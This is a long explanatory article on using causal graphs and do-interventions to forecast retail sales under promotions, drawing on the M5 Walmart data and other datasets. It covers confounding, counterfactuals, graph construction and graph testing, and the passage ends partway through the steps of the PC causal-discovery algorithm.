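# Using causal graphs and interventions to forecast retail sales under promotions and store-level factors

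## Two questions a sales forecast can answer

Retail sales forecasting estimates how many units of a product a store or chain will sell in a coming period. Retailers use these forecasts to order stock, schedule staff and plan prices. The scale is large, with more than a billion product-and-store combinations at Walmart according to *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018), a review of research and practice. A promotion, usually a temporary price cut with or without a display or an advertisement, is one of the few influences on sales that the retailer controls. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of such an action, as distinct from what usually accompanies it.

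A planner who manages ice cream for a supermarket chain might ask two questions. The first is "What will we sell next week?" The promotion calendar is already fixed, and the stores need a forecast so that they can order enough. The second is "What will we sell if we cut the price by 20%?" The same forecasting model produces an answer to both, because price is one of its inputs and the planner can enter a lower one. However, only the second answer depends on why prices were low in the past.

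Chains tend to discount ice cream when they expect high demand, so weeks with low prices are often weeks when stores would have sold more at any price. A model fitted to those sales records associates low prices with high sales. This pattern improves forecasts as long as the chain keeps choosing its discounts in the same way. But if a planner proposes a discount when no surge in demand is expected, the model still adds the extra sales from a surge, so its forecast is too high.

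Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, reduce the problem to one line of algebra. Let β be the price elasticity, the percentage change in units sold for a one per cent change in price. Let D be demand conditions that the retailer senses but the data do not record, and let δ measure how strongly the retailer lowers prices when D is high. A model fitted to the resulting records then learns, in place of β, the slope

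β − δ · Var(D) / Var(log price).

Suppose β is −2 and the term after the minus sign is 0.5, so the fitted elasticity is −2.5. A 20% price cut would raise sales by about 56%, but the model forecasts about 75%. Collecting more years of data under the same pricing habit would make the estimate of −2.5 more precise without moving it towards −2.

The same paper tested for this gap in real sales records for snack crackers and breakfast cereals. The true price effect in those records is unknown, so the test raised the price by 10% in each model's inputs and counted how often the sales forecast fell, as it should. On cereals, the most accurate of the six forecasters was LightGBM, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, but its forecast fell in only 84% of cases. Double machine learning, an econometric method designed to isolate the effect of price, forecast less accurately (an error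 of 44% of sales volume against 37%) but got the direction right every time. Results for crackers were similar, though a different model was the most accurate. A model can get the direction right and still be badly wrong about the size of the effect, so the paper also used a simulated market with a known price response. When simulated prices reacted to hidden demand, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted response to price. Without that reaction, more data generally improved both.

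The same distortion affects estimates of what promotions add to sales. Forecasters usually split a promoted week's sales into a baseline, the sales expected without the promotion, and an uplift, the sales the promotion adds. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, generated store data with known uplifts, in which simulated merchants promoted more often in weeks of high hidden demand. LightGBM estimated the uplift at 1.26 times its true value, and a neural network built to separate baseline from uplift estimated it at 1.33 to 1.40 times. When promotions were scheduled at random, the ratios were 1.09 for LightGBM and 1.14 for one fitted copy of the network, so more than half of the excess came from the scheduling. Both models still picked the right weeks to promote, but stock ordered to match the network's uplift estimates was off by nearly half of the true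 uplift.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. An arrow from "promotion" to "ice-cream sales" means that changing the promotion can change sales, but the size of the effect has to be estimated from data. Judea Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the arrows one leaves out. For example, leaving out an arrow from a rival's prices to a chain's own promotions means assuming that the chain's buyers ignore those prices when they plan promotions. Forecasters mostly use directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

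A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Promotion → sales is a path, and so is promotion ← summer → sales. The arrows from summer are there because the chain schedules ice-cream promotions for the summer, when people also eat more ice cream. Summer is a confounder, a common cause of the promotion and of sales, and it makes the two move together even if the promotion has no effect on sales.

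A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. If the promotion brings more people into the store and some of them buy ice cream, footfall is a mediator on the path promotion → footfall → sales. An analysis that holds footfall fixed leaves out the part of the promotion's effect that acts through footfall.

A collider is a variable that two others cause. For example, a promotion or a late delivery can empty an ice-cream freezer, and the two are generally unrelated. But among the weeks when the freezer ran empty, those without a promotion probably had a late delivery, while those with one may well have had an on-time delivery. Looking only at these weeks therefore creates an association between promotions and on-time deliveries, so an analyst who compares promoted with unpromoted weeks in this group is partly comparing on-time deliveries with late ones. Statisticians call this Berkson's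 paradox.

Summer and footfall both correlate with promotions and with sales, but correlations alone cannot show that summer is a confounder and footfall a mediator. Pearl concludes that statistical methods alone cannot detect or correct confounding. Someone who knows how the stores work has to record that knowledge in the graph. They can then use a rule called the back-door criterion to find which variables to hold fixed.

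### Observing a promotion and setting one

The planner needs a conditional forecast for Monday's question and an interventional forecast for Tuesday's. The conditional forecast, E[sales | promotion], is the expected sales when a promotion is observed, given how the chain has scheduled promotions so far. The interventional forecast, E[sales | do(promotion)], is the expected sales if someone sets the promotion by decision.

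The do-operator has an exact meaning. Write the ice-cream graph as two rules, one per arrow-receiving variable:

- promotion = f(summer, other reasons)
- sales = g(promotion, summer, other influences)

Applying do(promotion) replaces the rule for promotion with "promotion = yes" and leaves the rule for sales unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into promotion. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), a later summary by Pearl, defines the altered graph this way. The arrow from summer to promotion is removed, but the arrow from summer to sales remains. The conditional forecast averages over the weeks that actually had promotions, most of them in summer, while the interventional forecast averages over summer and winter weeks in their ordinary proportions.

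The two forecasts are the same when nothing that affects sales also affects the promotion, for instance if the chain picks promotion weeks at random. They are also the same within a given type of week and store if the model's inputs include every confounder and no variable that the promotion affects. Retail data seldom meet this condition, since a buyer's hunch that a week will be strong is not recorded.

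*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl 2013, originally a 1995 conference paper) uses the price of coffee to show the difference between observing a price and setting one. In its model, households buy 19 − 1.8 × price units on average, and the price in turn rises with the quantity demanded. The usual price is $5 and usual demand is 10 units. If an observer sees a price of $7, expected demand is 9.66 units, only slightly less than usual, because a high price is also a sign of strong demand. If a government sets the price at $7, the price no longer indicates strong demand, and expected demand is 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.4 units. Using the observed figure to forecast the effect of a price control would therefore predict about a tenth of the true drop in demand.

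Past data can understate or overstate the effect of price, depending on how prices respond to demand. In the coffee market, prices rise with demand, so the data understate the effect. Ice cream discounts deepen when demand is high, so the data overstate it. The coffee model also differs from a DAG because price and demand cause each other. In weekly store data, such loops usually become sequences over time, in which this week's price affects this week's sales, which then affect next week's price.

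### Asking about a promotion that has already run

After the promotion, the planner may have to report what it achieved, and so asks, "What would we have sold last week without it?" This is a counterfactual question about one particular week. The planner now knows that week's actual sales, which no forecast could have included.

Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes the counterfactual calculation. The forecaster works out how far the week's actual sales departed from the model, switches the promotion off in the model, and recomputes with the departure kept in. For example, a model expects 120 tubs in a promoted week and 80 without the promotion, and the store sells 140. If the unexplained extra is a flat 20 tubs, the store would have sold 100 without the promotion, so the promotion added 40. If the extra is proportional, one sixth above expectation, the store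 would have sold about 93, so the promotion added about 47. The week happened only once, with the promotion on, and no experiment can rerun it. Counterfactual answers therefore need an assumption about the mechanism as well as the arrows in the graph.

Balke and Pearl's coffee model can also answer a counterfactual question. Suppose households are currently buying only 4 units of tea, when the model would expect 8. Tea sales rise with the price of coffee, so low tea sales suggest that coffee is currently cheap, possibly because demand for it is weak. Given the low tea sales, the model predicts that setting the price of coffee at $7 would reduce demand for it to 5.13 units, compared with 6.4 in the interventional forecast, which did not take current tea sales into account.

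### Where the idea came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first path diagrams in the 1920s, pairing equations with arrows because an equation alone does not show which side is the cause. Economists adopted the equations, and in 1943 Trygve Haavelmo treated an intervention as a change to them. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold modeled fixing a price by deleting the equation that normally determines it. In the early 1990s Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines represented this deletion by removing arrows from the graph. Pearl introduced a calculus for the operation in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, and gave the standard account in his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009).

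Marketing researchers and econometricians had meanwhile met the same difficulty in their data. They call a price endogenous when it responds to demand that the analyst cannot see. By the 1990s they had methods for handling this, which Hong and colleagues trace through studies of brand choice and the cereal market. Iyer recounts how work on promotions divided the extra sales into brand switching, changes in purchase timing and larger purchases, and contributed to forecasting systems such as PromoCast. This research also examined what a price cut causes, though most of it used no causal graphs.

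Forecasters were late to take up causal graphs. In a survey of their field, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) listed causality among the things forecasters do not know and wrote that Pearl's theoretical developments were "yet to be evaluated empirically". Feng Li's *A Forecaster's Review of Judea Pearl's Causality* (2023) then explained the framework through a retail example, using a small graph of stores, promotions and sales modelled on the M5 competition, a public contest in forecasting Walmart's sales. Li wrote that there was "still relatively little focus on causality" in time series forecasting and had found no earlier review of the book from a forecaster's perspective. The 2026 experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Iyer begin to provide the missing empirical evidence, at least on how large the errors of ordinary forecasting models are.

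### Which decisions need which forecast

Store replenishment is the clearest case for a conditional forecast. Fildes and colleagues describe it as a daily task for each product in each store, carried out after others have set the prices and promotions. Confounding is useful here. If buyers discount deeply only when they expect a strong week, a deep discount carries information about demand that no other input contains, and a store using a model without that information would order too little. In the section *Correlation, causation and forecasting* of their forecasting textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos write that confounding "is not really a problem for forecasting". They use the word for predictors too closely correlated to separate, which differs from the sense above, but the advice holds in both senses as long as the promotion policy (the chain's rule or habit for deciding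 when, where and how deeply to promote) stays the same. They make an exception for forecasts of what-if scenarios.

Price and promotion planning consists of such scenarios. At category level, Fildes and colleagues note, a retailer chooses the number, depth and frequency of promotions for perhaps a year ahead, and each candidate plan needs its own interventional forecast. The online fashion retailer Zalando receives much of its stock at the start of a season and cannot reorder it, so its forecasts serve mainly to set discounts. In *Deep Learning based Forecasting*, Kunz, Birr and colleagues (2023) say they should be interested in the forecast under do(discount), but Zalando's system produces the ordinary conditional forecast. They leave a fuller causal treatment to future work and, in the meantime, build the model so that forecast demand can only rise as the discount deepens. This guards against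 the wrong-direction errors that Hong and colleagues counted, but the forecast can still rise too steeply.

A single promotion may need both kinds of forecast. The planner needs an interventional forecast to decide whether to run it. The stores then need a forecast to decide how much to order, and the conditional one works well if the planner chose the week the same way as in the past. But if the chain now lets a pricing algorithm choose without using the buyers' hunches, a deep discount no longer signals a strong week, and stores that order by the old pattern will be left with unsold ice cream.

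## Checking what the data can answer

To forecast a promotion's effect, a planner needs records of past promotions, sales, and whatever led the chain to promote when it did. Few datasets contain all three, and gaps are easier to deal with before fitting a model. Forecasters often practise on the M5 data because anyone can download them, and the gaps in M5 are common in other datasets too.

### What M5 contains

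*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the organisers' account of the contest, describes the data. Walmart supplied daily unit sales from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016 for 3,049 products (1,437 foods, 1,047 household goods and 565 hobby items) in ten stores, four in California and three each in Texas and Wisconsin. Each product in each store is one series, which makes 30,490. Many papers quote 42,840 series, but that figure also counts totals by product, department, category, store and state, which add no information because they are sums of the same sales.

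Besides sales, the files contain:

- the price of each product in each store, as a weekly average
- a calendar of holidays and events, such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, which cover about 8% of days
- a daily flag for each state showing whether shoppers can spend SNAP benefits, the food assistance that the US government pays to low-income families

No M5 file has a promotion column, although the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page lists promotions among the variables. The organisers write that SNAP days "serve as promotions", but these days follow a government timetable that Walmart cannot change, so a planner cannot infer the effect of a price cut from their effect on sales.

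M5 also lacks stock levels, so a day with no sales may mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. Products have codes such as HOBBIES_1_001 instead of names, so a planner can't tell which ones are ice cream. Stores also have codes, and M5 gives their state but not their address or size. Li's M5-based example includes the intervention do(store size), but M5 doesn't have the data to estimate its effect. Even if Walmart had published the sizes, there would be only ten stores to compare.

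The M5 files also leave out store history that could affect sales. *walmart sales analysis*, a notebook that charts the files, shows sales at two Wisconsin stores jumping in 2012 and sales at one California store sinking until 2015 and then recovering. An extension or a rival's closure could explain such a jump. Forecasters who can't ask Walmart about the cause can only note the date and avoid comparing promotions from before and after it.

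### Inferring promotions from prices

If the data has no promotion flag, analysts have to infer promotions from prices. They usually choose a reference price, which is what the product normally costs, and mark a week as promoted if its price is far enough below that. If a tub of ice cream costs $5.00 for two months, $4.00 for one week and then $5.00 again, any reasonable rule marks the $4.00 week as a 20% discount.

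The notebook prints ten weeks of real prices for one hobby product in a California store, starting in July 2013. The product cost $9.58 for the first two weeks and $8.26 for the other eight. The table below applies two rules for setting a reference price, one using the highest price of the previous eight weeks and the other using their median, or middle, price. Early in the series, when there are fewer than eight previous weeks, both rules use as many as there are.

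| Week | Price | Discount from highest price | Discount from median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9.58 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $8.26 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | $8.26 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | $8.26 | 14% | 7% |
| 6 to 10 | $8.26 | 14% | 0% |

If a promotion is any discount of 10% or more, the highest-price rule finds eight promoted weeks and the median rule finds two. Both are wrong if $9.58 was a brief launch price and $8.26 the regular one, because then there was no promotion. Since the choice of rule changes which weeks count as promoted, running the later analysis under several rules would help show whether the estimated uplift depends on that choice.

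Weekly averaging hides short promotions. A 20% discount that runs only on Saturday and Sunday lowers the week's average price by about 6%, which is below the 10% threshold. The week then counts as unpromoted, its extra sales go into the baseline, and the estimated uplift is too small. Clearance sales cause a different error. A store may cut the price of a product because it is selling badly, and a price rule cannot distinguish that from a planned promotion.

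Price data also don't show whether a product was displayed at the end of an aisle or pictured in a flyer. *Forecasting sales with Bayesian networks* (2021), a case study of one supermarket product, used separate records of in-store and catalogue promotions. Given weekly sales of 175 units, its model estimated a 67% probability of an in-store promotion, 32% of a catalogue promotion and 1% of no promotion. In that dataset, the type of promotion fully determined both the price and the product's place in the store, so even these records cannot separate the effect of the lower price from that of the better position. An analyst with only the prices would attribute the combined effect to the price cut.

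### Whether entrants knew the prices in the test weeks

Contest entrants had to forecast sales for the 28 days from 23 May to 19 June 2016. If they knew the prices for those weeks, their task was like forecasting for a store after the chain has fixed its promotion calendar. If they did not, they also had to guess the prices, and the results would be weaker evidence of how useful prices are.

Accounts conflict on whether entrants had future prices. Lokad, a supply-chain software company, placed sixth of 909 teams in a parallel contest that used the same data but asked for ranges instead of single forecasts. Lokad wrote in a blog post about the result that entrants had only past prices, and that models would have used prices more if the organisers had supplied future ones.

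M5 entrants had the test-week prices from the start, so a team that ignored them did so by choice. In the first release, which the notebook describes, sales stop at day 1,913 (24 April 2016), but the price file runs to week 11621, the last week in the calendar, which contains 19 June. The R Project documentation for a small extract of M5 also notes that prices may change in "both training and test set".

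### What outside variables added to accuracy

The M5 results are from 2020. For each series, the contest compared the forecast errors with the size of ordinary day-to-day changes in sales:

RMSSE = √[ mean of (actual − forecast)² over the 28 test days ÷ mean of (sales today − sales yesterday)² over the training days ]

The final score, where lower is better, weighted each series by its dollar sales and gave equal weight to twelve levels of aggregation, from Walmart's total sales down to sales of one product in one store. Planners decide on discounts at the product-store level, which made up only a twelfth of the score.

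The organisers ran several standard methods for comparison. Exponential smoothing forecasts from past sales, giving recent days more weight. ARIMA models relate sales to their own past values and past forecast errors. The versions marked "td" forecast total sales and then split the total among products and stores. The version marked "bu" forecasts sales of each product in each store and adds up the results.

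| Method | Outside variables | Error, total sales | Error, one product in one store | Error, average of 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES_td (exponential smoothing) | none | 0.470 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| ESX (the same, with outside variables) | SNAP days, events | 0.350 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| ARIMA_td | none | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| ARIMAX (the same, with outside variables) | SNAP days, events | 0.374 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
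| ES_bu (exponential smoothing) | none | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Winning entry (LightGBM) | prices, SNAP days, events | 0.199 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

Adding outside variables to exponential smoothing (ESX) reduced its error by 5.7% on average and by 25.5% for total sales, but made almost no difference for sales of a single product in a single store. Adding them to ARIMA (ARIMAX) reduced its error by 13% on average. Both models used only two outside variables, the number of states with a SNAP day, from 0 to 3, and a flag for special events. Neither used prices, although Makridakis and colleagues attribute the gain to information about promotions and special events. Both models split their forecast of total sales by each product's share in the last 28 days of training, so they could not respond to a discount on a single product. ES_bu, which used no outside variables, scored slightly better than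 ESX.

A variable can improve a forecast by standing in for something else, so even a large gain in accuracy would not show that the variable affects sales. SNAP days, for example, always fall between the 1st and the 15th of the month, so comparing them with other days also compares the first half of the month with the second, when shoppers may have less money left for other reasons. The notebook finds an unusually large "SNAP effect" on California food sales on Thursdays in November. It attributes this to Thanksgiving, which falls on the fourth Thursday and probably lowers sales on one of the non-SNAP days. Estimating SNAP's effect on sales requires separating it from these other influences, while forecasting with the SNAP flag does not. The three states' different SNAP schedules help with this separation.

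A variable can also have a large effect on sales but barely improve forecasts. Suppose a product sells 100 units in an ordinary week and 150 when it is on promotion, which happens one week in fifty. A forecaster who always predicts 100 is wrong by an average of one unit a week. Adding a promotion flag would reduce the average error by only about 1% of sales, even though the promotion raises sales by half.

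Something like this probably happened in M5. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* that Walmart keeps its prices constantly low, and prices that seldom change do little to explain changes in sales. Lokad's team used no price data, and by its account neither did the winner of the contest it entered. In the main contest, the fourth-placed entrant and other leading teams found price variables important, but the organisers don't report how much those variables helped. We can't estimate the effect of a 20% discount on sales from either result.

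Later studies use richer data but still mostly measure forecast accuracy. *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) uses 46,841 daily series of hygiene products from 446 stores of a retailer in Southeast Europe. The data include nearly everything missing from M5: promotion flags, stock levels, store size and location, and the number of competitors within a kilometre. XGBoost, a tree-based method similar to LightGBM, had the lowest error when trained separately on each product group, beating several neural networks.

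The study lets a user set planned prices and promotions in a simulation, as a planner would want to. But the accuracy test covers only promotions that the retailer chose to run, so it does not check the simulation's answers to what-if questions. The forecasts span 26 weeks, but the tree-based models predicted one day at a time using information up to the day before, which a planner deciding on a promotion months ahead would not have. The neural networks did no better when tested in the same way, so the ranking of the models may well hold, but the reported error is lower than a planner should expect. The researchers also discarded products that were out of stock. If successful promotions tend to empty the shelves, this removes some of the best ones from the data.

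### Other retail datasets

When M5 lacks a variable, another dataset may have it. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) lists the variables in several datasets from Kaggle, the website that hosted M5. These include data from a 2014 Walmart contest, the German drugstore chain Rossmann, and Corporación Favorita's grocery stores in Ecuador. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the Chinese online grocer Dingdong, presents a recent dataset. The last column of the table gives the questions each dataset can help answer, provided the analyst can also account for why the promotions took place.

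| Dataset | Sales | Prices and promotions | Store details | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | Daily units of 3,049 products in 10 stores, 2011–2016 | Weekly prices, no promotion flag | State | Effect of a price change on one product |
| Walmart 2014 | Weekly dollar sales by department, 143 weeks, 3,331 series | Markdowns | Size, type | Effect of markdowns on a department's revenue; differences between large and small stores |
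| Rossmann | Daily revenue of 1,115 stores, 942 days | Promotions, no prices | Type, assortment, state, competitors | Effect of a promotion on a whole store's revenue |
| Favorita | Daily units by product in 54 stores, 2013–2017 | Promotions, no prices | City, state, type, cluster | Effect of promoting a product or not, without regard to depth |
| FreshRetailNet-50K | Hourly units of 863 products at 898 sites, March–June 2024 | Discounts | City | Effect of a deeper discount, with stock-outs marked |

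The unit of sales matters as much as the list of variables. The 2014 Walmart and Rossmann datasets record sales in money, which combines price and quantity. If a 20% price cut raises unit sales by 25%, revenue does not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and an analyst looking only at revenue would conclude that the discount had no effect.

Rossmann's data also include past customer counts, a mediator like footfall in the ice-cream example. These counts can help show how much of a promotion's effect comes from extra visitors.

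Favorita has far more promotions to learn from than M5 because the chain relies on promotions and discounts to drive sales. Theodorou and colleagues compared M5 with Favorita and with a Greek supermarket chain that also relies on promotions, and found only small differences overall. But they compared only the sales series, leaving out prices, promotions and other external variables. So M5 may be a fair test of forecasting methods but of little use to a chain that promotes heavily and wants to learn about its own promotions. Published counts of Favorita series also differ, with 174,654 in Theodorou and colleagues' paper and about 210,000 in Bojer and Meldgaard's, so anyone comparing results should check which series each study kept.

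FreshRetailNet-50K is the only dataset in the table that marks the hours when a product was out of stock. This matters because deeper discounts went with more stock-outs. After adjusting for holidays, sales with a discount were typically 1.43 times the usual level, but this figure only compares weeks that Dingdong chose to discount with weeks it did not. The data cover about three months, so they cannot show a full year's seasons. The 898 "stores" are local warehouses that deliver online orders within three kilometres, so the results may not apply to shops where customers walk past displays.

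None of these five sets records why a chain ran each promotion. Data from Dominick's Finer Foods, a Chicago supermarket chain, are a partial exception among public datasets because researchers changed some of its prices as an experiment. Companies often keep the reasons in planning documents, which show when a buyer fixed the promotion, what sales forecast the buyer had at the time, and whether a supplier paid for it. A forecaster who can join these records to the sales data has a better chance of estimating a promotion's effect than one with many more years of sales data alone.

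## Drawing the graph for a chain of stores

Public datasets seldom record why a chain ran a promotion, so the forecaster has to write the reasons down, and a causal graph is one way to do it. Li starts with three arrows, for store data like M5:

- store size → sales
- location → sales
- promotions → sales

Few retailers would dispute any of these. Li makes stronger assumptions by leaving out other arrows. No arrows connect store size, location and promotions to each other, and the graph has no common causes. The direct arrow is then the only open path from promotions to sales, so a forecaster could measure the effect of promotions by comparing average sales in promoted and unpromoted weeks, and the effect of size by comparing large stores with small ones. If this graph were right, the conditional and interventional forecasts would be equal.

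Li mentions a possible back-door path from store size through promotions to sales. A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the cause, but none of the graph's three arrows points into store size. Such a path would exist in a larger graph where, for example, location influenced both a store's size and its promotions.

### Adding the arrows one at a time

A chain can't fit a large store on a small city-centre plot, so location affects store size. Location also affects sales directly, so it confounds the relationship between store size and sales, and part of a large store's higher sales may come from its site. In the simulated market for facial tissues that Hong and colleagues used, the number of nearby households and the floor space, both taken from profiles of real stores, determine how much each store normally sells.

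Store size affects promotions if a chain's buyers keep some of them for stores with room for an end-of-aisle display. In Hong and colleagues' simulation, a promotion covers one brand in every store of a chain, so store size doesn't affect it. The Chicago chain Dominick's, by contrast, set prices separately for 16 zones, as Lai and Bessler (2015) report in *Price discovery between carbonated soft drink manufacturers and retailers*. If forecasters can't find out how a chain plans its promotions, they should draw the arrow from store size to promotion, because leaving it out is the stronger assumption.

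Season affects promotions and sales, as in the ice-cream example, but its timing can vary from place to place. Hong and colleagues used influenza reports to set the timing of peak tissue sales in each region. Season also affects most other things that change from week to week, including rivals' prices and what suppliers will pay for.

Competitors' prices affect sales because shoppers switch stores, and they affect promotions because the chain's buyers respond to them. For example, one of the four price tiers at Dominick's was called "Cub-Fighter", apparently after Cub Foods, a rival supermarket chain. Competitors' prices also depend on a store's location, since a store with a discounter across the road faces lower prices.

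Supplier funding affects promotions. An ice-cream maker may pay for part of a discount, and the buyer then runs a promotion the chain would not have funded alone. The graph has no arrow from funding to sales, because shoppers don't know who paid for the discount. It would need that arrow if the maker also advertised on television in the same weeks.

Last week's sales and leftover stock, meaning what remains in the store at the end of that week, affect this week's promotion when a buyer sees a freezer full of unsold tubs and cuts the price. Leftover stock also affects sales directly, since a store that starts the week with an empty freezer may lose sales until the next delivery. If buyers fix promotions further ahead, say eight weeks, last week's sales come too late to influence them, and the arrow into promotion should start from the sales the buyers had seen when they decided.

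The planner may also know of a local festival that no dataset records, and schedule a promotion for that week. The festival raises ice-cream sales even without a promotion, so it is a confounder that the forecaster cannot hold fixed. Hong and colleagues include a hidden variable for each product, store and week to represent local events or advertising. In the data that Iyer generated, a rise of one standard deviation in hidden demand multiplied the odds of a promotion by about 2.7. Drawing the festival in the graph and marking it as unrecorded shows which comparisons it distorts.

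The finished graph has these arrows:

- location → store size, competitors' prices, sales
- store size → leftover stock, promotion, sales
- season → supplier funding, competitors' prices, leftover stock, local festival, promotion, sales
- supplier funding → promotion
- competitors' prices → promotion, sales
- local festival (unrecorded) → promotion, sales
- leftover stock → promotion, sales
- promotion → sales
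- last week's sales → leftover stock, promotion
- last week's promotion → leftover stock, sales
- last week's leftover stock → leftover stock

An arrow runs from last week's promotion to sales because shoppers who filled their freezers may buy less the following week. Iyer's generated data include a 15% dip of this kind. The arrow from this week's promotion to sales covers the promotion's whole effect within the week, including its effect through footfall.

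Anyone who knows the chain can now look at the graph and challenge its assumptions. For example, it has no arrow from a promotion to competitors' prices in the following week, which would be wrong for a chain so large that its rivals respond. It also treats a promotion as one variable. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, shows daily sales of bottled water in a European store where the promotions with the highest sales were not those with the deepest price cuts. In such a store, display and price cut need to be separate variables.

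Five of the graph's nine variables (store size, supplier funding, competitors' prices, leftover stock and the festival) are missing from M5.

### Unrolling the graph over several weeks

Promotions affect sales and sales affect later promotions, so a graph with one node for promotions and one for sales would contain a loop. Gupta and Surendran (2025), of the home-improvement chain Lowe's, describe a similar problem in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*. An executive uses a sales model to predict the effect of 5% more marketing. The extra demand would reduce inventory, which is also an input to the model, so leaving inventory at its old level gives a misleading answer.

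Giving each week its own copy of the variables removes the loop. For promotion, sales and leftover stock over three weeks, the arrows are:

- within week 1: stock 1 → promotion 1, sales 1; promotion 1 → sales 1
- from week 1 to week 2: sales 1 → stock 2, promotion 2; promotion 1 → stock 2, sales 2; stock 1 → stock 2
- within week 2: stock 2 → promotion 2, sales 2; promotion 2 → sales 2
- from week 2 to week 3: sales 2 → stock 3, promotion 3; promotion 2 → stock 3, sales 3; stock 2 → stock 3
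- within week 3: stock 3 → promotion 3, sales 3; promotion 3 → sales 3

Season, supplier funding, competitors' prices and the festival also have a copy for each week, while location and store size have only one because they rarely change. Every arrow now points forward in time or runs from stock to promotion to sales within a week, so no chain of arrows returns to its start.

The unrolled graph also shows that a variable can have two roles. Leftover stock in week 2 is a mediator for the week 1 promotion, which helped determine how much was left, and a confounder for the week 2 promotion, because it influences both the buyer's decision and that week's sales. A forecaster studying one promotion can treat stock as one or the other, but the effect of a plan covering both weeks involves both roles.

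Each copy has to cover a period short enough to separate cause from effect. If a store cuts its price on Thursday because sales were poor from Monday to Wednesday, weekly data put the cause and the effect in the same week, and the graph again has a loop between price and sales. Daily copies would remove the loop.

### Testing the graph

Data can contradict a graph only where the graph leaves out an arrow. An association between two variables is consistent with an arrow in either direction, but a missing arrow usually implies that the two are unrelated once the analyst holds certain other variables fixed.

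The finished graph has no arrow from location to promotion, although several paths connect them. Holding a mediator or a confounder fixed blocks a path that runs through it. A collider blocks a path by itself, as long as the analyst holds neither the collider nor anything it causes fixed. The paths from location to this week's promotion fall into three groups:

- Some arrive through a recorded cause of the promotion, such as location → store size → promotion. Holding all six recorded causes fixed blocks them.
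- Some arrive through the festival, such as location → sales ← festival → promotion. This week's sales are a collider here, so the path is already blocked.
- Some arrive through an effect of the promotion, such as location → sales ← promotion. A collider blocks these too.

The six recorded causes of promotions are store size, season, supplier funding, competitors' prices, leftover stock and last week's sales. Among store-weeks that match on all six, the graph implies that city and suburban stores promote equally often. Suppose the matched records show promotions in 70 of 200 city store-weeks and 50 of 200 suburban ones. If location made no difference and each store-week were a separate decision, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But if the chain decides for a whole region at once, the records may contain only a dozen decisions, and such a gap would often arise by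 chance. Exact matches on six variables are rare, so in practice an analyst would fit a model that predicts promotions from the six causes and test whether adding location improves it.

A failed check shows that the graph or the data is wrong, but not how. Buyers may take location into account, in which case the graph needs an arrow from location to promotion. Some towns may hold more festivals than others. Store size may be recorded only as small, medium or large, so location still predicts the size differences within each category. Hidden demand may also last for several weeks, as it does in Iyer's data. Then, if two stores sold the same amount last week, the one in the poorer location probably had the stronger hidden demand, and a planner who senses that demand will promote there this week. Asking the planner is often the quickest way to choose between these explanations.

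Passing a check is weak evidence. This check would pass whether or not the festival influences promotions, so it can't detect the confounder that most distorts the estimated uplift. *Algorithms*, the documentation of the causal-falsify package for Python, describes tests for hidden confounding that compare several environments, which could be stores. A failed test can mean either that there is hidden confounding or that the way stores schedule promotions is related to how their customers respond.

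A large graph implies many independences to check, and some checks can fail by chance even if the graph is correct. With 11 separate checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43%. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a graph's number of failures with those of graphs that have the same arrows but shuffled variable names. In simulated and real data from fields such as biology and cloud monitoring, the test did not reject the true graph and was likely to reject wrong ones.

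The test is part of DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference. In PyWhy's worked example *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, the true graph passed all 11 of its checks and did better than 90% of the graphs with shuffled labels, so about one in ten shuffled graphs did equally well. Beating shuffled graphs is a low standard for retail, because many of them would have sales causing the season.

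### Several graphs for the same data

Wrong graphs can pass every check because different graphs can imply the same independences. Suppose that promotions and sales are related overall but unrelated among weeks with equal footfall. Two of the graphs that fit are:

- promotion → footfall → sales
- promotion ← footfall → sales

In the upper graph, promotions bring in shoppers, who then buy. In the lower graph, the chain runs promotions in weeks when it expects the store to be busy, and they have no effect on sales. No amount of sales data can distinguish the two graphs without further assumptions, but only the upper one predicts that the next promotion will raise sales. Knowing that the chain's buyer chose the promotion before the week began does not settle which graph is right, because the buyer may have had a forecast of footfall.

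If promotion → footfall ← sales were the true graph, footfall would be a collider and promotions and sales would be unrelated overall, so an association between them in the data would rule the graph out. But a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it fits any data.

### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery is the name for methods that search for a graph in the data. Constraint-based methods use independence tests. The best-known is the PC algorithm, which Lai and Bessler set out in steps:

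1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or with some of their neighbours held fixed.
3. Where A and C are each joined to B but not to each other, check whether holding B fixed was what made A and C independent. If not, B is a collider, and both arrows point into it.
4. Direct as many other lines as possible without creating a new collider or a cycle.

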